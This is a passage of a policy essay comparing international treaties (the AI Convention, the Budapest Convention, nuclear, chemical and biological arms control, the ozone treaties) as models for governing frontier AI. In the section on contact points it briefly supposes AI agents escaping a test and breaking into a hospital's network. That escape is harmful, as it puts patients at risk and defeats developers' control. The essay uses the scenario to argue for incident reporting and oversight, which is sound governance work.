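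Governments can also fail to address present harms when catastrophic risks aren't competing for their attention. Geopolitical Monitor's *Grok Shows the World What Ungoverned AI Looks Like* discusses sexual images of children that people made with Grok, xAI's chatbot. It describes this as an easy case, since no country protects such images as free speech, and argues that the global response still failed. This supports the demand for more attention to existing harms, but it also gives less reason to hope that governments will cooperate on a danger they do not yet agree exists.

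The AI Convention contains some preventive duties. Article 16 requires measures to identify, assess, prevent and mitigate risks to human rights, democracy and the rule of law, considering how severe and probable the effects are. Where appropriate, these measures must require tests before an AI system's first use and after significant changes.

Article 16(4) goes furthest, requiring each party to "assess the need for a moratorium or ban" on certain uses of AI that it considers incompatible with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. A government that took this view of facial recognition at political demonstrations would have to consider whether to prohibit it. The government could decide that a lesser measure was enough, and another party could reach the opposite conclusion about the same technology.

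The clause is a weak basis for a limit on frontier AI. It concerns uses, but a dangerous model may exist before anyone uses it. The convention's exemptions for research, defence and national security narrow the clause further, and ICT4Peace considers the national security exemption "particularly elastic". A government may go further than the convention requires, so it could stop dangerous training runs on its own territory. But every party would have to accept an amendment to the convention that obliged the others to do the same.

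## What still carries over, and which other treaties fit better?

Thomas Schneider, the Swiss diplomat who chaired the AI Convention's negotiations, said in a February 2026 speech in Delhi that AI was too broad for any single institution or instrument to solve every problem (transcribed in Digital Watch's *Building Trusted AI at Scale Cities Startups & Digital Sovereignty*, 2026). He does not expect the treaty to control AI by itself, so it may still do what he wants even if it cannot stop a dangerous training run.

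### The case for a flexible treaty

Schneider (2024), in *The Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights*, compares AI with engines, describing engines as replacing repetitive physical labour and AI as replacing repetitive cognitive labour. No single treaty governs engines. Over two centuries, governments and engineers have written thousands of rules on the machines, the roads they use and the people who operate them. The rules for airliners are similar nearly everywhere because airlines operate globally, while the rules for cars vary more. Schneider expects AI law to grow in the same piecemeal way, with many other binding and non-binding rules alongside the AI Convention.

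In this scheme, the convention supplies principles that each country fits into its own legal system. National laws would differ but be "interoperable". For example, one country might let a person challenge an AI-assisted welfare decision in court, while another might send the case to an ombudsman. If both required records explaining the decision, a software company could build one system for both countries.

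Defenders also value wide membership. In Swissinfo's *US stooge or neutral Swiss?*, Schneider said that all 46 Council of Europe members had wanted a treaty with global reach. Kristian Bartholin, the negotiating committee's secretary, argued that Europeans would be protected only if the main producers of AI also followed basic standards. Campaigners told Swissinfo that the negotiators had conceded too much by letting countries exclude private companies in order to win the American signature. A weaker treaty that includes the United States could still protect Europeans better than a strict one without it, but the United States has signed the treaty and has not yet ratified it.

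As the negotiations were ending, Hickok and Shattuck (2024) proposed a different compromise in *Time for An International Treaty on Artificial Intelligence*. The treaty would still have covered private companies, but reluctant countries would have received more time or, if absolutely necessary, exceptions for specific purposes. The Budapest Convention similarly lets a country opt out of most of its article on hacking tools without weakening the article for other countries. The negotiators may not have had this choice, because several governments had threatened not to sign a treaty that covered private companies.

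The text is also general because the negotiators were short of time and relied on abstract principles, according to an expert who helped shape the treaty and whose remarks appear in a session summary in Digital Watch's *The Council of Europe Framework Convention on AI*. According to the preamble, further instruments may supplement the convention. Rotenberg (2025), in *Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights*, presents the convention as building on the Council's earlier work on cybercrime and data protection. He took part in the drafting and, like most of the treaty's defenders, has an interest in its success.

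The Council of Europe attributes the Budapest Convention's success to a combination of common standards, follow-up and training. The Council's cybercrime activities have involved more than 186 countries. Training matters because a country can copy a law without having anyone who knows how to use it, and many regulators have no staff who can examine an AI model.

The AI Convention will be harder to copy, because it imposes a duty to adopt "measures to respect human dignity" but leaves legislators to write the law. Some countries may copy the EU's AI Act instead.

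In Delhi, Schneider said he hoped the convention would enter into force "very soon", but it still has only one ratification. He had told Swissinfo in 2024 that it would take "ten or 20 years" to see whether the convention worked. That is reasonable for a treaty on rights, but a limit on frontier AI would have to work much sooner.

### Contact points for AI incidents

Some parts of the older treaties could be useful for AI almost immediately, such as the Budapest Convention's network of round-the-clock contact points. Under Article 35, each contact point must provide or arrange immediate help with technical advice, preserving data, collecting evidence and locating suspects. If another office handles extradition or legal assistance, the contact point must be able to reach that office quickly.

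Suppose AI agents escape from a test in California and break into a hospital's network in Brazil on a Saturday night. The hospital can see that the attack comes from rented servers but not who is behind it. The Brazilian contact point calls the American one, which gets the server company to preserve its logs and asks the large AI developers to check their tests. One of them recognises its agents and stops them. Hugging Face waited four days for an answer after disclosing its break-in, and a hospital could not wait that long.

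The network also requires little of each country, which needs only one contact point to reach all the others. It worked because governments had a shared interest in it, and they also share an interest in warning one another about AI incidents.

However, Article 35 applies only to criminal matters. An escape that nobody intended may not be a crime, so an AI version would have to cover accidents. Governments would also have to require frontier developers to report serious incidents and keep someone on call who can stop a test. Otherwise the American official in the example would depend on the companies' goodwill.

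A nuclear treaty is a better precedent for accidents. After the Chernobyl reactor exploded on 26 April 1986, the Soviet government said nothing publicly for two days, until detectors in Sweden had picked up the radiation. Governments adopted the Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident five months after the explosion. It took effect in October, because only three states had to accept it first. A party must promptly warn any country that could be seriously affected by radiation from an accident, whether or not anyone has committed a crime.

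A reactor accident is hard to hide because radiation reveals it. A break-in by AI agents can look like ordinary hacking, so a government or company that stayed silent might never be found out. A legal duty on developers to report would therefore matter even more for AI than for reactors.

### Police and privacy regulators

Police can use the Budapest Convention as it stands for most AI-enabled crime. Suppose a caller in Brazil uses a cloned voice to trick a company into transferring money, and police trace the voice to a commercial AI service in Japan. The police can then ask Japan to have the account records preserved, and request them through mutual legal assistance, the formal procedure by which one country gathers evidence for another. The evidence could include the prompts and recordings the caller uploaded.

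Japan would generally have to preserve the data even if the act were not a crime there, but it could refuse to hand the data over for that reason. It could also refuse a request that threatened its security or other essential interests. A larger problem is that a criminal who runs an open-weight model at home leaves no records with an AI company. Police would have to rely on phone and payment records, as they do in other fraud cases.

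Article 9 of Convention 108+ suits automated decisions. It gives people the right not to be subject to a decision that significantly affects them and is based solely on automated processing, unless their views are considered. They can also ask for the reasoning behind the processing. Article 15 requires independent supervisory authorities that can investigate, intervene and rule on violations.

If a bank refuses a woman a loan because of an AI-generated score, for example, she could ask for the reasoning and then complain to the authority, which could demand the bank's records. The treaty's method works here because the person, the organisation and the decision are all known. If the bank bought the system abroad, authorities in different countries can also coordinate investigations.

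The word "solely" creates a loophole. The bank could have an employee approve every refusal with one click and argue that a human had made the decision. Regulators would need to find out how often employees overruled the score and whether they had the time and authority to do so. Convention 108+ is also not yet in force, although many national laws already contain similar rights.

### Treaties with inspectors

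None of these features would let one government check another's secret training run. *Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024) looks for guidance in five agreements on technologies with both peaceful and military uses.

| Agreement | How members check one another | Breach or dispute | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear safeguards | Inspections by an international agency | An opposition group exposed Iran's secret programme in 2002 | UN sanctions and a 2015 deal, which the United States left in 2018 |
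| START treaties | American and Russian inspections, satellites and data exchanges | Russia halted inspections in 2022 | Russia suspended its participation in 2023 |
| Chemical Weapons Convention | Routine and short-notice inspections | Syria used chemical weapons after joining in 2013 | Members suspended some of Syria's rights in 2021 |
| Wassenaar Arrangement on exports | Exchanges of information about sales | Russia blocked updates to the control lists | Other members imposed controls separately |
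| Biological Weapons Convention | National reports and consultations | The Soviet Union ran a secret programme from 1973 to 1991 | Defectors exposed it |

Under nuclear safeguards, a country declares its nuclear material to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). Inspectors measure the material, seal containers, install cameras and compare what they find with the country's accounts. The agency treats 8 kilograms of plutonium as roughly enough for a bomb, and aims to detect the loss of that much unused plutonium within a month. It cannot punish a country that cheats, so its board refers serious cases to the UN Security Council.

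This method relies on a scarce material that every nuclear weapon needs. Advanced chips are the closest equivalent for AI. But a month may be too long, because a large enough data centre could finish a big training run in days.

The inspection rules of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) would also cover the wrong countries if applied to AI. The treaty requires safeguards in states without nuclear weapons, while the five nuclear powers it recognises accept only the inspections they choose to offer. An AI treaty that copied this arrangement would require inspections in Brazil and Japan but not in the United States or China.

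The START treaties are a better model in this respect, because the two leading powers inspected each other. Under New START, the latest of them, each side could make up to 18 on-site inspections a year, and each agreed not to interfere with the other's satellites. Wasil and colleagues suggest that an American-Chinese AI agreement could borrow from these provisions. But missiles belong to governments and are easy to count, whereas most frontier AI is inside companies' data centres.

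New START was also vulnerable to disputes unrelated to missiles. President Vladimir Putin suspended Russia's participation over Western support for Ukraine. Both countries said they would keep to the warhead limits, but they could no longer check this through inspections, and the treaty expired in February 2026. An American-Chinese agreement on AI could similarly break down over Taiwan or chip exports.

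### What the chemical treaty adds

The Chemical Weapons Convention is the most useful of these precedents for regulating companies. Many toxic chemicals have ordinary industrial uses, so private firms own many of the plants that need checking. Governments declare these plants, and the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) inspects them under rules that let firms protect trade secrets. An AI treaty could use a similar arrangement for data centres.

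The Chemical Weapons Convention defines a chemical weapon largely by purpose. A toxic chemical counts as one unless its owner intends it for a permitted use and holds types and quantities consistent with that use. This definition covers poisons invented after governments wrote the treaty. It also lets inspectors compare what a company holds with what its stated use requires. A pesticide company, for example, would struggle to justify a tonne of nerve agent. An AI model is harder to judge this way, because people can use the same weights to write accounting software or to attack a bank's computer systems.

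Any member of the Chemical Weapons Convention can demand a "challenge inspection" of another at about 12 hours' notice, and the suspected country cannot refuse. The OPCW's Executive Council can stop the inspection only by a three-quarters majority, or 31 of its 41 members, so a powerful country could not block it with a few allies. A similar rule in an AI treaty would help with undeclared data centres, which ordinary visits to declared sites would miss.

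But no government requested a challenge inspection in the convention's first 25 years. Accusing another country strains diplomatic relations, and an inspection that finds nothing can embarrass the accuser. The procedure may still have deterred some cheating, although that is hard to show. The lack of requests gives little assurance that a government would demand to inspect a rival's data centre because of suspicious electricity use.

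### A ban without inspectors

The Biological Weapons Convention, in force since 1975, prohibits a whole class of weapons but has no formal way to verify compliance. Its members submit annual reports on laboratories, disease outbreaks and vaccine production. In 2024 it had 187 parties and a permanent support staff of three. Like the AI Convention, it relies mainly on governments to report on their own conduct.

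The Soviet Union joined the Biological Weapons Convention and then ran Biopreparat, a secret programme that began in 1973 and employed more than 50,000 people. It produced anthrax and smallpox, some of it prepared for delivery by intercontinental missile. Outsiders learned the programme's scale only after a senior scientist, Vladimir Pasechnik, defected to Britain in 1989.

This record is discouraging for anyone who hopes insiders will reveal secret AI projects. The earlier whistleblower example assumed that each person had a 2 per cent chance of speaking out in a year. If Biopreparat had employed 50,000 people throughout those 16 years, Pasechnik's defection would represent one major disclosure in 800,000 person-years, a rate thousands of times lower. The comparison is rough because many employees probably did not know the programme's purpose, but the case still shows that a closed state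 can keep a very large programme secret.

Experts began studying ways to verify the convention in 1991, but in 2001 the United States rejected the resulting draft protocol. Wasil and colleagues give two reasons. An American negotiator argued that a country could still hide work at undeclared sites, and the government also worried about companies' proprietary information. Both objections can be true, because inspections can be intrusive enough to expose trade secrets and still too weak to catch a determined cheat. An AI treaty could easily fail for the same reason.

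### Lessons from the five agreements

Wasil and colleagues conclude that verification is essential. Their cases support this, but inspectors did not discover either of the large secret programmes. An opposition group exposed Iran's nuclear programme, and defectors exposed Biopreparat, the Soviet biological weapons programme. Inspectors were still useful in Iran, where they could confirm the allegations, but the biological treaty gave nobody the right to inspect Biopreparat. An AI treaty would therefore need good intelligence and protected whistleblowers as well as inspectors.

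Other treaties also offer lessons about voting. The IAEA guarantees 13 of the 35 seats on its board to countries with advanced nuclear technology, and other countries compete for the remaining 22. A similar arrangement could give the United States and China permanent seats on an AI board without letting them control it. By contrast, members of the Wassenaar Arrangement decide everything by consensus. If an AI treaty used that rule to update a list of restricted chips, a country that profited from selling them could block every change.

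Members also expect benefits. The IAEA helps countries use nuclear energy, and the OPCW supports the peaceful use of chemistry. Wasil and colleagues think an AI institution could share useful applications with countries that comply. The offer would appeal most to countries without a frontier developer. The United States and China already have the technology, so they would need a different reason to accept inspections.

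All five agreements had weak enforcement. Russia used its Security Council veto to protect Syria, and the OPCW could do little more than report what had happened and suspend some of Syria's rights. An AI treaty that relied on the Security Council would face American and Chinese vetoes as well.

### Where the nuclear analogy fails

*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that use nuclear history to draw lessons for AI. Many discuss an "IAEA for AI", but most of these also stress how poorly the model fits. Software changes quickly and is harder to monitor than nuclear material. Private companies lead AI development, whereas governments controlled early nuclear programmes. The bombing of Hiroshima also gave governments a common understanding of the danger, and they have no equivalent for AI.

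Some works respond by proposing controls on chips as the counterpart to controls on uranium. Hatz reports that advocates of this approach acknowledge two limits. Chips are harder to detect than uranium because they are not radioactive, and the release of a trained model's weights, which anyone can then copy, has no nuclear parallel.

The politics differ as well. In 1946 the United States proposed the Baruch Plan, under which an international body would have controlled dangerous nuclear work. Hatz cites an argument that the Soviet Union rejected the plan because it seemed designed to preserve American dominance. The NPT became possible two decades later, when both superpowers were vulnerable and wanted to stop other countries from getting the bomb. China could see a limit that froze the current American lead in AI as another attempt to preserve American dominance.

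Hatz still considers the analogy useful because it provides concepts such as deterrence, shows which past mistakes to avoid and makes ambitious proposals easier to discuss. The last point has some historical support, because governments seriously considered international control of nuclear technology in the 1940s. But the review included only works that explicitly used a nuclear case to make recommendations about AI, so their authors presumably found the comparison worthwhile. An analogy that is useful even when it fails may also help researchers more than treaty negotiators, who need to know which clauses would work.

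According to Hatz, one study of American nuclear cooperation with the Soviet Union, Russia and China found that complex safety technology was hard to share without trust, because discussing it could reveal sensitive information. For the same reason, American and Chinese AI companies may find it easier to agree on how to report an accident than to compare the safeguards inside their models.

### A framework followed by limits

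The ozone treaties are the best-known example of a general agreement that quickly led to binding limits. The 1985 Vienna Convention committed its parties to research and "appropriate measures" but did not limit any chemical. The Montreal Protocol, signed two years later, required countries to cut their consumption of the main chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), which were then common in refrigerators and spray cans.

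The protocol calculates a country's consumption with a simple formula:

consumption = production + imports − exports

Governments can partly check these figures, because one country's exports should appear among another's imports. A limit on AI chips could use similar accounts, especially since few companies make the most advanced chips. But chips stay useful for years, so inspectors would have to track the total stock as well as each year's additions. If they missed 5,000 chips a year, the unrecorded stock would reach 35,000 in seven years, slightly more than the 32,000 in the earlier training example.

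The Montreal Protocol also gave countries strong reasons to join. Members had to stop importing CFCs from non-members and, later, stop exporting CFCs to them. Developing countries got more time to comply, and from 1990 a fund helped them pay for the change. Hatz describes a proposal called "Chips for Peace" that would apply a similar idea to AI. Members would regulate frontier developers, share AI's benefits and jointly limit non-members' access to essential inputs such as chips.

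Two of the conditions behind the Montreal Protocol's success are missing for AI. CFC manufacturers could stay in business by selling substitutes, but a company that gives up training a more capable model has no substitute that does the same job. A secret training run also leaves no trace in the atmosphere, whereas CFC emissions can be measured there. In 2018 scientists reported that CFC-11 emissions were rising again after countries should have stopped making it, and later measurements traced much of the increase to eastern China.

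In *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025), Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues try to combine several of these precedents in a "Compute Pause Button". One co-author works for PauseAI, which campaigns for a pause in AI development. They propose building limits into the hardware, tracking chips from factory to user, and controlling exports and production, and they consider all three necessary. For instance, built-in limits are of little use if buyers can get unrestricted chips elsewhere, and production quotas depend on knowing where the chips go.

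Al Ramiah and colleagues would trigger the pause at a compute threshold that experts revise regularly. If a new model matched an older one's test results with less compute, the experts could lower the threshold. This addresses one way compute limits become outdated. Because the measurements could be imprecise, Al Ramiah and colleagues include a substantial safety margin. They set out what a pause would require without assuming that governments are ready to adopt one.

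### A hybrid convention

Villalobos and Maas propose a new framework convention, separate from the AI Convention and open to all states, to avoid choosing between a broad, vague treaty and a narrow, detailed one. Existing treaties offer some precedent for this design. For example, the Basel Convention on hazardous waste contains detailed rules on moving waste between countries but left liability for damage to a later protocol.

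Their convention would set general duties on subjects where governments still disagree, alongside the early specific duties and list of future protocols discussed above. The specific duties would include bans on some dangerous systems, and the treaty would have a way to check compliance from the start.

They would also give members economic benefits, such as access to markets or AI technology. The conference of the parties could improve the checks over time without a new protocol for every change.

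Their design would help the rules keep up with AI somewhat, but governments would still have to ratify the protocols. Governments adopted the Basel Convention's liability protocol in 1999, and it was still not in force 25 years later. Villalobos and Maas acknowledge that states may ratify the parent treaty and then reject the protocols that give it substance.

Even the ozone timetable would be slow for AI. The Montreal Protocol took effect a little under four years after governments concluded the Vienna Convention. If the length of tasks that AI models can handle kept doubling every 196 days, the slower of the trends discussed earlier, it would grow about 130-fold in that time. So the hybrid convention would need a quick way to change numerical limits, such as the Montreal Protocol's adjustments. Its conference could perhaps be given that power, but Villalobos and Maas focus on its control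 over the checks.

The proposal is less convincing on verification. Villalobos and Maas want an international institution to have the power to verify compliance from the start. If governments refuse, Villalobos and Maas suggest starting with basic checks and improving them later. That could work well for a duty to publish safety policies. But if a treaty limited training, basic checks could miss the secret project that mattered most, and a country with a strong reason to cheat would also have a reason to oppose better checks.

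Villalobos and Maas cite UN General Assembly resolutions calling for "safe, secure and trustworthy" AI as evidence that states already share some aims. But states can agree on those words much more easily than on which models to ban. Villalobos and Maas suggest prohibiting, for example, highly advanced systems capable of longer-range planning. Companies already sell agents that plan and carry out long tasks, so negotiators would have to decide how much planning is too much, and the most successful developers would want a high limit.

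The economic incentives are more promising, at least for countries outside the race. If the largest markets accepted AI systems only from developers that met the treaty's safety standards, a developer in a smaller country would have a strong reason to comply. Airlines face a similar rule, since a country can refuse entry to aircraft without a valid airworthiness certificate. Following aviation's example would therefore require more than Schneider suggested, because international aviation depends on common minimum standards as well as shared principles.

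The United States and China would be harder to influence in this way. Each has a huge domestic market and its own frontier developers, so neither depends much on the other's permission to use AI. Access to advanced models may also become less attractive to outsiders, because Chinese companies already publish models only a few months behind the frontier.

Despite these weaknesses, some of the machinery would be useful before governments agreed on any limit. The first treaty could set up incident contact points, a technical staff and a register of new chips, and let members test inspection methods at volunteer data centres. If an accident later persuaded governments to limit frontier training, they could build on these arrangements. However, Villalobos and Maas warn that such a treaty could create an illusion of comprehensive regulation and displace better solutions.

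### A precedent for each problem

No single treaty suits all of these problems. The table gives the best-fitting precedent for each and what it would still lack.

| AI problem | Best-fitting precedent | What would carry over | What the precedent lacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rights abuses | Convention 108+ | Independent authorities and the right to challenge automated decisions | It is not in force, covers only personal data and may miss decisions with token human approval |
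| AI-enabled crime | Budapest Convention | Shared offences, preservation of data and mutual legal assistance | Russia and China are outside, and open-weight models may leave no company records |
| Cross-border incidents | Budapest contact points, with the nuclear accident convention's duty to warn | A constantly available office in each country and prompt warnings, even without a crime | Neither requires AI developers to report, and outsiders may not recognise an AI accident |
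| Limits on frontier training | START for mutual inspection, the Chemical Weapons Convention for company sites and the Montreal Protocol for updating limits | Inspections of the leading powers, protection for trade secrets and limits that members can tighten | None has a proven way to find secret training, and the United States and China have not agreed on a limit |
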